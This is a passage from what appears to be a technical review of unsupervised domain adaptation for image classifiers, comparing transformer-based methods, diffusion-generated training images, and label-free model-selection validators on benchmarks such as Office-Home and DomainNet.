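$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pseudo}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_j[\hat{y}_j].$$

Here $p_j[\hat{y}_j]$ is the probability the model gives to that label. Wrong pseudo-labels can train the model to repeat its own mistakes. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a source-only DeiT-S trained on product pictures classified 50.2% of clip art correctly, so about half of its raw pseudo-labels would be wrong on that task.

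One remedy is to use only confident predictions. Another is to correct the labels using the arrangement of the features, assuming that images with features close together probably show the same kind of object. Ma and colleagues do this in three steps, repeated at intervals during training.

1. For each class, average the features of all target images, weighting each image by its predicted probability of belonging to the class. The result is the center of the class.
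2. Give each target image the label of the nearest center.
3. Train on the new labels.

If the classifier labels a mug as a bucket, this procedure can correct the label when the mug's features lie among those of other mugs. But if the classifier labels most of the mugs as buckets, the "bucket" center will sit among the mugs and the correction will make the labels worse. In Ma and colleagues' method, this procedure averaged 77.2% on Office-Home, while labeling each image by its five nearest neighbors averaged 73.6%.

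SHOT, from 2020, uses information maximization and pseudo-labels of this kind, and adapts without access to the source images. It averaged 71.8% accuracy on Office-Home with a ResNet-50 and was among the strongest CNN methods when the first transformer methods appeared.

### Five methods built for transformers

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers combined these losses with changes to the transformer itself. The table gives the Office-Home averages of five well-known methods.

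| Method | Backbone | Pretraining | Source-only | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVT | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, version not stated | 78.7 | 83.6 |
| CDTrans | DeiT-S | ImageNet-1K | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| CDTrans | DeiT-B | ImageNet-1K | – | 80.5 |
| SSRT | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1K | 75.5 | 85.4 |
| PMTrans | Swin | ImageNet-21k | – | 89.0 |
| FFTAT | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, version not stated | 75.5 | 91.4 |

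The CDTrans figures come from the comparison tables of Ma and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues. The PMTrans figures come from *Feature Fusion Transferability Aware Transformer for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Yu, Huang and Zhang, 2024), which introduced FFTAT. That paper lists an average of 89.0% for PMTrans, but the twelve accuracies it prints average 88.2%. The 84.8% for Real-World to Product is probably a misprint for 94.8%, which would give the listed average. No source-only score accompanies the PMTrans results, but Kim and colleagues measured 80.9% for a source-only Swin-B with the same pretraining data.

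The backbones and their training differ, so the last column can't be used to rank the adaptation techniques. Even the same ViT-B/16 design starts 3.3 points higher in TVT than in SSRT. An ablation, which removes or replaces one component and keeps the rest, gives a better idea of what each technique contributes.

### Weighting patches by transferability

TVT is based on the observation that some parts of an image look much the same in both domains and others don't. A ViT keeps a separate token for each patch, so a method can treat the patches differently. TVT replaces the last of the ViT's twelve blocks with one that works as follows.

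1. A second domain discriminator looks at each patch token and outputs the probability that it came from a source image.
2. The entropy of that output, in bits, is the patch's transferability. A patch with probability 0.5 scores 1, one with probability 0.9 scores 0.47, and one with probability 0.99 scores 0.08.
3. The class token attends to the patches as usual, but the block multiplies each patch's attention weight by its transferability.

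In symbols, with $q$ the query of the class token and $T$ the list of transferabilities,

$$\Bigl(\mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\Bigr) \odot [1; T]\Bigr) V,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the 1 leaves the class token's weight on itself unchanged. A blank patch of background may be highly transferable without showing anything about the object. That is why TVT multiplies by the attention weight, which is supposed to reflect how informative a patch is, instead of using transferability alone.

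TVT also keeps the discriminator on the class token and adds information maximization, so its total gain has three parts. On Office-Home the average rises in these steps:

| Model | Average | Added by the step |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only ViT-B/16 | 78.74 | – |
| With adversarial alignment of the class token | 80.30 | 1.56 |
| With patch discriminator and weighting | 81.30 | 1.00 |
| With information maximization | 83.56 | 2.26 |

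So 3.8 of the 4.8 points come from losses that work equally well with a CNN. The patch step adds the other point, but the ablation doesn't separate the effect of the new attention weights from that of the extra adversarial loss on the patches. There are also no repeated runs to show how much an average varies by chance.

Even the patch step doesn't strictly need a transformer. A CNN's last layer also has a grid of positions, and an earlier method, TADA, weighted regions of a ResNet's features by how transferable they were. The weighting also fades as the domains become aligned. If the patch discriminator could not distinguish the domains at all, every patch would score 1 and the block would be an ordinary attention block.

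### Paired images and separate class tokens

CDTrans makes the closest use of attention itself. It pairs a source image with a target image that seems to show the same kind of object, and passes them through the transformer together. Alongside ordinary self-attention within each image, it computes cross-attention, in which the queries come from one image and the keys and values from the other:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_s K_t^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_t.$$

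For each patch of a photographed kettle, the model takes information from the patches of a drawn kettle that resemble it most. The output of the branch that mixes the two images supervises the branch that processes the target image alone. Only the second branch can classify new images without a paired image.

This does require attention layers, but it also requires correct pairs, and finding them without target labels raises the pseudo-labeling problem again. Early CDTrans results on DomainNet suggest that matching can fail badly. When the source was quickdraw, a domain of very rough line drawings, the small model averaged 1.7% over the five targets, while a source-only DeiT-S averaged 13.6%. For the base-size model on the same tasks, Sun and colleagues listed 1.8% and Yu and colleagues later listed 30.7%, so the failure was evidently avoidable.

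Ma and colleagues' own method, WinTR, keeps the source and target domains apart instead. It gives the transformer two class tokens, each with its own classifier. One token learns from source labels and the other from target pseudo-labels, and a mask stops the two from attending to each other. The method corrects the pseudo-labels using features from the source token, because that token has learned only from true labels. Another loss pulls source and target features of the same class together.

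With a DeiT-S, WinTR averaged 77.2% on Office-Home, 2.5 points more than CDTrans with the same backbone. Ma and colleagues also tested several changes:

| Version of WinTR | Office-Home average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 77.2 |
| No mask between the class tokens | 76.3 |
| Pseudo-labels corrected with the target token's features | 76.2 |
| MMD in place of the class-by-class loss | 76.2 |
| Neither class-by-class loss | 74.6 |
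| Pseudo-labels from nearest neighbors | 73.6 |

The mask, the part that depends most directly on the transformer, adds 0.9 points. How the method corrects its pseudo-labels matters four times as much. MMD, a loss that ignores classes, does only one point worse here than a loss that uses them, possibly because the separate pseudo-label loss already keeps the classes apart.

### Perturbing and mixing images

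A third group of methods changes the target images, or the features computed from them, and trains the network to handle the change. SSRT avoids CDTrans's pairing problem by pairing each target image with an altered version of itself, so the two always show the same object. Its training step has four parts.

1. Choose one of three places in the ViT at random: before the first, fifth or ninth block.
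2. Take the target image's tokens $b$ at that point and shift them toward those of another random target image, $b_r$, to get $\tilde{b} = b + 0.3\,(b_r - b)$.
3. Run both versions through the remaining blocks and obtain two sets of class probabilities.
4. Penalize the difference between the two, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but only for images where the model gives some class a probability above 0.4.

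The divergence is not symmetric, so SSRT picks its direction at random each time. The penalty makes predictions stable around each target image but doesn't make them correct, since a model that gives the same answer for every image satisfies it perfectly.

SSRT therefore checks for collapse during training by counting how many different classes the model predicts in each batch of target images. Every 1,000 steps, it compares the average count across successive stretches of training. If the average has dropped by more than one class, SSRT restores the last saved copy of the model, resets the strength of the perturbation and the penalty to zero, and gradually raises it again. If the model collapses again soon after, the next increase takes twice as long.

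The check makes no difference on Office-Home, where accuracy is 85.4% with or without it. On DomainNet, it raised average accuracy from 1.8% to 13.0% over the five tasks with quickdraw as the target. Without it, the model adapted from clip art to quickdraw ended at 96.9% on the source and 0.3% on the target. However, the check can only detect a loss of variety, so a model that labels mugs as buckets and buckets as mugs would pass.

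The self-refinement penalty raised the Office-Home accuracy of Sun and colleagues' adversarial baseline from 81.05% to 85.43%, twice the gain from information maximization. Perturbing the raw pixels instead of the tokens still gave 85.0%, so almost all of that gain is available to any network that takes images as input. Perturbing tokens adds 0.4 points on Office-Home and 1.0 on DomainNet.

PMTrans combines patches from a source image and a target image into a composite, and trains the network to treat it as intermediate between the two domains. Cutting images into patches suits a transformer, but a CNN could train on the same composites.

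FFTAT combines mixing with TVT's patch weighting. Its transferability graph extends the weighting to attention between patches. If patches $a$ and $b$ have transferabilities $c_a$ and $c_b$, the entry $M_{ab}$ is the average of $c_a c_b$ over the images in a batch. Ordinary blocks then compute

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top \odot M}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

A small $M_{ab}$ pulls the attention score toward zero before the softmax, which still gives a score of zero some weight. If the original score was strongly negative, the graph can even increase attention between the two patches. The formula therefore doesn't quite do what Yu and colleagues describe, which is to suppress attention between patches that transfer poorly. TVT does suppress that attention, because it multiplies after the softmax.

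The second component, feature fusion, mixes the patch tokens of all images from the same domain in a batch just before the last block. For image $i$ in a batch of $B$ images, the new token at each position is

$$\tilde{b}_i = \frac{2}{B+1}\,b_i + \frac{1}{B+1}\sum_{j \ne i} b_j.$$

With the paper's batch size of 16, each image keeps 12% of its own token and takes the remaining 88% from the other fifteen images, a far stronger mixture than SSRT's 30%.

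In FFTAT's ablation, nearly all of the gain comes from the fusion. Removing the graph lowers the Office-Home average from 91.4% to 90.6%, while removing the fusion lowers it to 84.5%, about a point above TVT. On VisDA-2017, removing the graph lowers accuracy by 0.3 points and removing the fusion lowers it by 9.3.

This result calls for some caution because the description of the method leaves open whether the fusion stays on during testing. If it does, each prediction depends on the other images in the batch. Test images often come in folder order, one class after another, so most of the features for a blurry mug would come from fifteen other mugs. Shuffling the test images or testing them one at a time would show whether the result depends on this grouping. The 91.4% is also higher than the 86.2% that Teterwak and colleagues got from a ViT-B/16 trained on labeled images from all four domains,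 although the pretraining and the test images were different.

### Generating target images

Recent work creates labeled training images in the style of the target. It uses diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Training such a model means adding noise to an image and teaching a network to predict the noise. If $z_0$ is a compressed version of the image and $\epsilon$ is random noise, the noisy version at step $t$ is

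$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. The network receives $z_t$, $t$ and a text prompt, and its loss is the squared error of its estimate of $\epsilon$. To generate an image, the process starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes the predicted noise.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Diffusion Fine-Tuning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, start from SDXL, a public text-to-image model, and keep its original weights fixed. Their method, MUSE, adds two small trainable corrections to each attention weight matrix $W_0$:

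$$W^{(m)} = W_0 + U_{\text{sem}}V_{\text{sem}} + U_{\text{sty}}\,\Omega^{(m)}\,V_{\text{sty}}.$$

The first correction, for content, is trained only on labeled source images, with prompts such as "a kettle". The second, for style, is trained only on unlabeled target images, with the prompt "an image", and has a separate small matrix $\Omega^{(m)}$ for each target domain $m$. One training run per source therefore serves all three targets. On Office-Home, training took 81 hours on one A100 GPU, compared with 196 hours for Terra, a 2024 method that needs a separate run for each source-target pair.

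MUSE then makes labeled target-style pictures in two ways. It generates 50 new images per class from noise, using the class name as the prompt and the target's style matrix. It also translates each source image by working backward to the noise that would have produced it, then removing that noise in the target's style. Each translated image keeps its original label. An existing adaptation method then trains on both sets and the unlabeled target images.

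*VT-DUDA*, by Qi, Berardini and colleagues (2026), follows the same overall plan. It adds a small network that turns a source image into ten extra prompt tokens, so that images of two different kettles no longer produce the same prompt.

The table shows Office-Home averages for three existing methods, alone and with generated images. MCC penalizes predictions that split their probability between classes, and ELS uses adversarial alignment with softened domain labels. Both use a ResNet-50, while SSRT uses a ViT-B/16. DCDM, from 2025, is another diffusion method.

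| Method | Alone | With Terra | With DCDM | With VT-DUDA | With MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 72.2 | 75.5 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| ELS | 71.8 | 76.3 | 73.6 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| SSRT | 85.4 | 85.6 | 86.5 | – | 88.2 |

Generated images help the CNN methods more than they help SSRT, so the technique doesn't depend on a transformer. SSRT with MUSE has the highest average in the MUSE paper, but that comparison leaves out PMTrans and FFTAT, which both reported higher scores. The DCDM column is also a little uncertain, because both 2026 papers print the same DCDM results for MCC and ELS, but one lists 200 generated images per class and the other lists 50.

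Translation accounts for most of the benefit. Combined with MCC, the full VT-DUDA method averaged 4.0 points above MCC alone. When trained only on images generated from noise, it averaged 73.5%, a gain of 1.3 points. Terra without translation scored 71.8%, slightly below MCC alone. The number of generated images also matters. Adapting from Art to Clipart with MCC, VT-DUDA scored 40.2% with 10 generated images per class, 50.5% with 25 and 57.8% with 50, while MCC alone scored 56.8% using the real Art images.

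A generated picture can also show the wrong object, which makes its label wrong, much like a bad pseudo-label. Some of the extra accuracy may come from SDXL's earlier training rather than from the unlabeled target images. SDXL was trained on captioned pictures and can draw a clip art kettle without any training on Office-Home. A classifier trained on SDXL's pictures never processes text, unlike methods that prompt CLIP with class names, but those pictures still reflect what SDXL learned from captions.

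## How are settings chosen when the target has no labels?

In most published work, researchers choose settings using the target labels, which a real user of unsupervised adaptation would not have. They could instead use a validator, a rule that scores trained models without target labels. Even with a good validator, the chosen model is usually several percentage points less accurate than the best one available. On Office-Home, that loss can cancel most of the accuracy gained from adaptation.

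### What there is to choose

Every adaptation method has settings that are not learned during training, including the learning rate, the weight $\gamma$ of the adaptation loss, and often method-specific ones such as SSRT's confidence threshold of 0.4. Target accuracy can also peak early and then fall, so researchers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and pick one afterwards. With 100 combinations of settings and 20 checkpoints for each, there are 2,000 candidates for a single transfer task.

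In ordinary supervised learning, researchers choose the settings that give the highest accuracy on held-out labeled images. In UDA, the held-out labeled images all come from the source, so accuracy on them doesn't measure accuracy on the target.

A careless choice is risky because many candidate settings are bad. In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) trained six adaptation methods with ten random combinations of settings on each of 21 transfer tasks. The share of checkpoints that beat the source-only model was 43% for MCC, 25% for DANN and only 15% for MCD, which trains the backbone to remove disagreements between two classifiers.

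### What the papers did

A 2021 study by Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 papers from leading conferences and the official code that came with 35 of them. In 30 of the 35, the code selected models by their accuracy on the full set of target labels, which is called oracle selection. In three more, the code used target labels in part. Only 11 of the 35 papers named a validator, and only two of those used the same one in their code. Six papers named a label-free validator that their code did not use, and in five of these the code used the target labels instead.

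The practice of using target labels to select models has continued since the survey. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects its own models without labels on two datasets, but notes that the results for all the methods it compares against are their best accuracies according to the labels. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) still describes model selection as unresolved.

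Musgrave and colleagues then re-ran algorithms from 20 papers and some simple baselines, using the same ResNet-50 and training procedure for all of them. They ran 100 random searches for each method on each transfer task, then averaged five runs with the best settings to get the final figure. This part of the study still used oracle selection but scored the models on target images held out from training.

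The methods' lead over the source-only model was much smaller in the re-run. In the papers from 2021, the best method's lead averaged 32.5 points on the Office-Home pair where it was largest, while the largest lead on any pair in the re-run was 12.7 points. The corresponding leads over DANN were 20.3 and 7.9 points. MCC had the highest average accuracy over all twelve pairs, at 69.8%, compared with 62.6% for the source-only model. Seven of the 29 methods and combinations scored below the source-only model even when target labels were used to help select them.

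Much of the difference probably comes from the baseline. Researchers rarely re-run old baselines, and the 46.1% that Yang and colleagues listed for a source-only ResNet-50 is 16 points below the re-run's figure. But Musgrave and colleagues acknowledge that the shared optimizer and learning-rate schedule may have suited some methods badly, so those methods could perform better than the re-run shows.

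### How validators work, and when they fail

The simplest validator is accuracy on held-out source images. It reliably detects failed training, but it can miss the best model for the target, because adaptation often lowers source accuracy slightly while raising target accuracy by more. In that case, selecting by source accuracy favors the unadapted model.

Target entropy is the average entropy of the model's predictions on the target images. Lower is better, so a network that confidently gives every image the same label gets a perfect score. The information maximization score $\mathcal{I}$, called InfoMax when used as a validator, penalizes that collapse. As in training, though, it can't detect when the model has swapped the labels of two classes of similar size.

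Deep embedded validation (DEV) tries to estimate the target error from source images. A domain classifier estimates how much more common each source image's features are in the target than in the source, and that ratio becomes the image's weight $w$. Suppose 80% of the source pictures look like photographs and 20% look like drawings, while in the target the shares are reversed. The photograph-like pictures get weight 0.25 and the drawing-like ones get weight 4. A model that mislabels 5% of the first group and 50% of the second has a source error of 14%, but its weighted error is

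$$0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 4 \times 0.50 = 0.41,$$

which is exactly its error on the target.

With few images the weighted average is noisy, so DEV adds a correction. If $L$ is the weighted loss of each image and bars denote averages, the estimate is

$$\hat{R} = \bar{L} - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L, w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}\,(\bar{w} - 1).$$

True weights average 1 over the source distribution. If the weights in a sample average 1.2, the sample contains too many target-like images, and the second term adjusts for that.

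*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced DEV as an unbiased estimate of the target error with bounded variance. In practice, its scores can become very large because the formula divides by the variance of the weights, which may be close to zero. The method also requires covariate shift in the features and some source images that resemble each kind of target image. Zhao and colleagues' example, where alignment matched source points with target points of the opposite label, violates the first condition. The source and target features coincide, so every weight is 1, and a classifier with no source errors gets a weighted error of zero while mislabeling the whole target.

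Soft neighborhood density (SND), from *Tune it the Right Way* (2021), measures how densely target images cluster. It computes the similarity between each target image's features and those of every other target image, turns the similarities into weights with a softmax, and takes the entropy of the weights. A high average entropy means that each image has many close neighbors, as one would expect if the network had grouped the images by class.

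However, the score is even higher when a network puts all the images in one cluster, which makes it useless for classification. Clipart has 4,365 images, or about 67 per class. If each class formed its own tight, well-separated cluster, every image would have about 66 close neighbors, and the score would be about $\log 66 \approx 4.2$. If the network gave all the images the same features, each would have 4,364 close neighbors, and the score would be $\log 4364 \approx 8.4$, twice as high.

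Musgrave and colleagues measured how much these weaknesses lower accuracy. They first discarded models whose source accuracy was below 98% of the source-only model's, then used each validator to choose the method, settings and checkpoint together. They ran this test on only four of the Office-Home pairs. The table gives average target accuracy.

| Validator | Selected model | Best model available | Loss |
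|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | 58.7 | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| DEV | 56.7 | 68.3 | 11.6 |
| SND | 1.5 | 68.1 | 66.6 |

On all four pairs, SND selected a model that did no better than chance. Choosing the model with the lowest SND score worked far better, with a loss of 14.1 points. The source-only model averaged 60.3% on the same pairs in the main re-run, so anyone using these validators would probably have done as well or better by skipping adaptation.

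Validators do better when the method is already fixed and they are used only to choose its settings and checkpoint. Over 11 transfer tasks from three datasets, using DEV to tune MCC lost an average of 3.3 points. Other combinations were erratic. Using InfoMax to tune ATDOC, a pseudo-labeling method, lost an average of 10.5 points, with a standard deviation of 17 points across tasks.

### A million checkpoints

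A year later, the same team ran a much larger test, saving 1,000,000 checkpoints from ten adaptation methods on 31 transfer tasks (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*). They compared 35 versions of eight validators by how well each ranked the checkpoints, using a rank correlation that gives extra weight to checkpoints with a high validator score or high accuracy. The correlation is 100 for a perfect ranking and −100 for a reversed one.

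These are the averages over the twelve Office-Home pairs, using the best version of each validator except entropy, which is for target predictions only:

| Validator | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out source images | 89.9 |
| DEV with normalized weights | 84.4 |
| ClassAMI | 77.8 |
| Target entropy | 47.4 |
| DEV | 32.2 |
| SND | −77.8 |

ClassAMI groups the features into clusters and measures how well the clusters match the model's predicted classes. The study that introduced ClassAMI also introduced a normalized version of DEV, which prevents extreme scores.

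The simplest validator was the best at ranking Office-Home models, but it did poorly on DomainNet126, a 126-class version of DomainNet. A score based on BNM did best overall on that dataset. BNM is an adaptation method that, like information maximization, rewards confident and varied predictions.

A validator that ranks models well overall can still choose a poor one, because only the top-ranked model is used. The next table shows Office-Home averages for four methods, each with the validator that ranked its checkpoints best across three datasets. The source-only model averaged 63.0%.

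| Method | Validator | Oracle selection | Validator selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | ClassAMI | 71.4 | 68.2 |
| BNM | ClassAMI | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| DANN | source accuracy | 68.1 | 63.5 |
| MMD | source accuracy | 66.9 | 63.3 |

DANN gains 5.1 points over the source-only model with oracle selection, but only 0.4 with source accuracy as the validator. On several pairs, the unadapted network ranked first because it had the highest source accuracy. MCC's gain falls from 8.3 points to 5.2 without oracle selection. These figures are slightly optimistic because Musgrave and colleagues used target labels to determine which validator suited each method.

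### Held-out target images and harder settings

A validator that scores models on their own training images may rank overfitted models too highly. Ericsson and colleagues therefore divided each target domain into three parts, for training, validation and the final test. All the better validators worked best on images that the model had not trained on. Holding out these images leaves fewer for adaptation.

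They tested 15 validators, and the top two both compared clusters with predicted classes, as ClassAMI does. The models these two selected averaged 66.3% over the six methods and 21 tasks, compared with 69.9% for oracle selection and 63.5% for a source-only model chosen by source accuracy. So less than half of the apparent gain from adaptation was available without target labels. MCC kept about 70% of its gain when its models were selected with V-measure, one of the top two validators.

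The failures were much worse without source images. On Office-Home, a source-free method called AAD averaged 65.7% with oracle selection but only 1.6% with one of the clustering scores, about the rate of random guessing. In test-time adaptation, SHOT reached 60.2% with oracle selection but no more than 35.6% with any validator, compared with 57.0% for the source-only model. Ericsson and colleagues had included the source-only model among the candidates, so selecting it would have avoided this loss in accuracy, but the validators ranked other candidates higher.

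SKADA-Bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yanis Lalou and colleagues, extends this kind of testing to data other than images. It focuses on shallow methods, which adapt fixed features instead of training a deep network, so it is less relevant to vision transformers.

### Agreement between models

The validators so far score each model by itself. Ensemble-based selection (EnsV) uses the whole pool of candidates instead. It averages their predictions for each target image, treats the most probable class as the correct label, and selects the candidate that agrees with these labels most often.

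The averaged prediction has a useful property. If model $k$ gives the true class probability $p_k$, then for $K$ models

$$-\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Bigr) \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (-\log p_k),$$

because the logarithm is concave. The average therefore has a loss no greater than the mean loss of the candidates, and so it can't be worse than the worst of them. It can still be wrong. If most of the candidates label mugs as buckets, the reference labels will too, and the candidates that share the mistake will get the highest scores.

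In *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested EnsV and eight existing approaches with 12 adaptation methods on five benchmarks. EnsV avoided picking the worst model in the pool, which none of the other eight did reliably. This is a modest standard, but it may matter more than a slightly better average to someone who has to deploy a single model.

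*Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) tests a refinement on seven transfer tasks with brain scans and chest X-rays. It uses each of 13 validators to select a checkpoint within every adaptation method, then averages the selected checkpoints' predictions to make the reference labels. The models chosen using these labels were on average 6.4 points less accurate than the best available, compared with 9.3 points for the best single validator. Averaging all the checkpoints, without selecting any first, gave a loss of 7.8 points, so averaging alone accounted for about half of the improvement over the best single validator.

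### Do transformers make selection easier?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ResNet-50, and few tests use transformers. One is in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026), a second medical study by the same group, which covers 11 transfer tasks, ten adaptation methods and over 80,000 checkpoints. It repeats one task, detecting pneumonia in children's chest X-rays after training on a different X-ray collection, with three other backbones.

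| | DeiT | ConvNeXt | ResMLP | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model available | 86.5 | 90.2 | 79.2 | 89.7 |
| Best validator's choice | 80.4 | 82.6 | 70.9 | 79.1 |
| Loss | 6.1 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 10.6 |

DeiT, the vision transformer, loses the least accuracy, but mainly because its best model is less accurate than ResNet-50's. ResNet-50 leads by 3.2 points with oracle selection, but DeiT leads by 1.3 with the best validator. A 1.3-point lead on one two-class task is too small to show which backbone is better. The table does show that a transformer still loses accuracy when its settings are chosen without target labels.

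Across all 11 tasks, the best validator for each task lost 6.4 points on average. Achieving even that requires knowing which validator will work on each task, and none was consistently best. On one transfer between two kinds of retinal scan, a BNM-based validator ranked one adaptation method's checkpoints well (correlation 0.88) but ranked another's partly in reverse (−0.42). Comparing different methods was harder still. On one brain-scan task, source loss had a 0.57 correlation with accuracy among BNM's checkpoints, but −0.04 among the top candidates from all the methods.

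The study also tried averaging the predictions of many selected models. On average, this did about as well as the best validator chosen in hindsight. On one chest X-ray task, however, accuracy was 55.1%, compared with 74.9% for the best validator's choice, because the average included poor models.

### Buying a few labels

Labeling a small number of target images is often a better way to choose. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* on 26 tasks, including the twelve transfer tasks of DomainNet126, with 200 adapted models each. On those twelve, labeling 100 random images and choosing the model that did best on them gave a model that scored, on average, only 1.3 points below the best one available.

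Their own method, CODA, starts from the models' agreement, as EnsV does, and then selects for labeling the images that should reveal most about which model is best. After 100 labels it lost 0.6 points on the same twelve tasks. Across all 26 tasks, it needed fewer than 25 labels more than half the time to find a model within one point of the best. It can fail badly when one class is much more common than the others. On a test of whether English sentences are grammatical, it settled on a model that always gave the same answer.

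Choosing models with target labels is no longer unsupervised adaptation, and it is still open to Musgrave and colleagues' objection that anyone with target labels should train on them. But a hundred labels is fewer than two per class on Office-Home, and so few may be more useful for choosing between finished models than for training a new one. Someone could also do both, though Kay and colleagues leave open how best to divide the labels.

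### What oracle scores still measure

Researchers usually defend oracle selection as a measure of a method's upper limit. Musgrave and colleagues accept this use in research, and the argument has some merit because training and selection are separate problems. A better validator might later find the good models that a method already produces. If a method can't beat the source-only model even with oracle selection, no validator can make it do so, at least with the settings tried. Xiong and colleagues also use oracle scores to show that adaptation usually produces a good model, even when nobody can identify it without labels.

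The limit, however, depends partly on luck and on how many candidates the researchers tried. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 65% on images like those in Art. With 2,427 test images, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about one point. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 measured accuracies would be about 1.8 points above the true accuracy. Checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes, so the real bias is smaller, but it still grows with the number of candidates. Trying 100 settings for a new method while copying the baseline's score from an older table therefore gives the new method an advantage.

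The source-only model's settings should be chosen the same way as the adapted models'. In Ericsson and colleagues' study, oracle selection raised the source-only average from 63.5% to 65.6%, which reduced the average gain from adaptation from 6.4 points to 4.3.

Upper limits also don't always rank methods in the order a user would see. In the same study, ATDOC beat BNM by 72.2% to 71.1% with oracle selection, but BNM won by 69.3% to 67.8% with V-measure selection. BNM was less sensitive to the choice of settings, an advantage that oracle selection doesn't show.

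## How much of the gain comes from adaptation, and how much from the backbone?

On Office-Home, moving to a larger backbone with more pretraining adds about three times as much accuracy as adding an adaptation method. The clearest figures come from Kim and colleagues, who used Real-World as the source and averaged accuracy over the other three domains. Their source-only ResNet-50 scored 64.1%. ConvNeXt-XL, pretrained on ImageNet-22K, scored 83.5% without adaptation, a gain of 19.4 points. Adding CDAN, an adversarial method from 2018, raised that by another 6.0 points to 89.5%.

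"The backbone" here means architecture, size and pretraining data together. ConvNeXt-XL has 15 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, and its pretraining used more than ten times as many images. Changing the architecture alone adds much less. In the same study, Swin-T, which is similar in size to ResNet-50 and was pretrained on the same data, beat it by 5.2 points over the twelve pairs, about as much as adaptation adds.

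Published averages seldom allow a split like this, because two papers usually differ in several ways besides the adaptation method.

### Source-only scores differ between codebases

To test how much the surrounding code matters, *UDA-Bench* took the original code of several adaptation methods, switched off every adaptation loss, and trained on the source labels alone. Target accuracy varied considerably between codebases, even though without those losses they should all produce the same source-only model.

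The researchers traced the variation to choices unrelated to adaptation:

- MDD, which trains the backbone against a second classifier that disagrees with the first, has a deeper classifier head.
- MCC's code adds batch normalization, which rescales features using the statistics of each batch, just before the classifier.
- CDAN's code averages predictions over ten crops of each test image.
- AdaMatch, which trains for consistent predictions, distorts the source images more strongly.

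If researchers copy competitors' scores from published papers and run only their own method, differences like these count as part of the new method's gain. The same problem affects the gain over a source-only model. The table below gives three estimates of what CDAN adds to a ResNet-50 when adapting from Real-World to the other three domains. The last row comes from the VT-DUDA paper by Qi and colleagues.

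| Where the scores come from | Source-only | CDAN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, both copied from earlier papers | 51.7 | 69.7 | 18.1 |
| Kim and colleagues, their own source-only run and the copied CDAN score | 64.1 | 69.7 | 5.6 |
| Qi and colleagues, both from one table | 61.2 | 73.2 | 12.0 |

CDAN's apparent gain is more than three times as large in the first row as in the second, though the CDAN score is the same. Kim and colleagues' comparison table makes the first-row gain look even larger, because it lists the average of the copied source-only scores as 46.1%. That average covers all twelve pairs, while the CDAN average covers three. The 12.0-point gain in the last row is probably the most reasonable of the three estimates, although two scores in the same table may come from different code.

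A stronger backbone can also make an adaptation method look helpful when it lowers accuracy. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* tests its method with a pretrained ViT on six Office-Home pairs, where it averages 74.7%. The paper's source-only ResNet averages 53.8% on the same pairs, so a table with only those two rows would suggest a gain of about 21 points. But the paper also includes a plain ViT-B, which averages 80.6% and beats the adapted ViT on all six pairs. The method did help in one setting with three source domains combined, raising accuracy on Clipart from 64.4% to 71.6%.

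### Results with one backbone for every method

*UDA-Bench* then re-implemented the adaptation methods in a single framework and ran them with ResNet-50 and the four newer backbones of similar size described earlier. It reports the relative gain, the increase in target accuracy divided by the source-only accuracy:

$$g_{\text{rel}} = \frac{a_{\text{adapted}} - a_{\text{source-only}}}{a_{\text{source-only}}}.$$

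The best method's relative gain from Art to Product was 18% with ResNet-50 and 8% with Swin. From photographs to clip art in DomainNet, it was 20% with ResNet-50, 10% with DeiT and 7% with Swin. A source-only Swin scored 55.5% on the DomainNet task, above the 54.5% that the researchers cite as the best published result for an adapted ResNet-50.

The ranking of methods also changed with the backbone. CDAN was the best method on the DomainNet task with Swin, ConvNeXt and DeiT, while MCC was best with ResMLP. When all methods used the same DeiT, PMTrans, the patch-mixing method built for transformers, did worse than CDAN on DomainNet. It also did worse on bird drawings than DALN, an adversarial method from 2022 that reuses its classifier as the discriminator. Much of PMTrans's published lead therefore probably comes from its transformer, since it was usually compared with older methods running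 on a ResNet-50.

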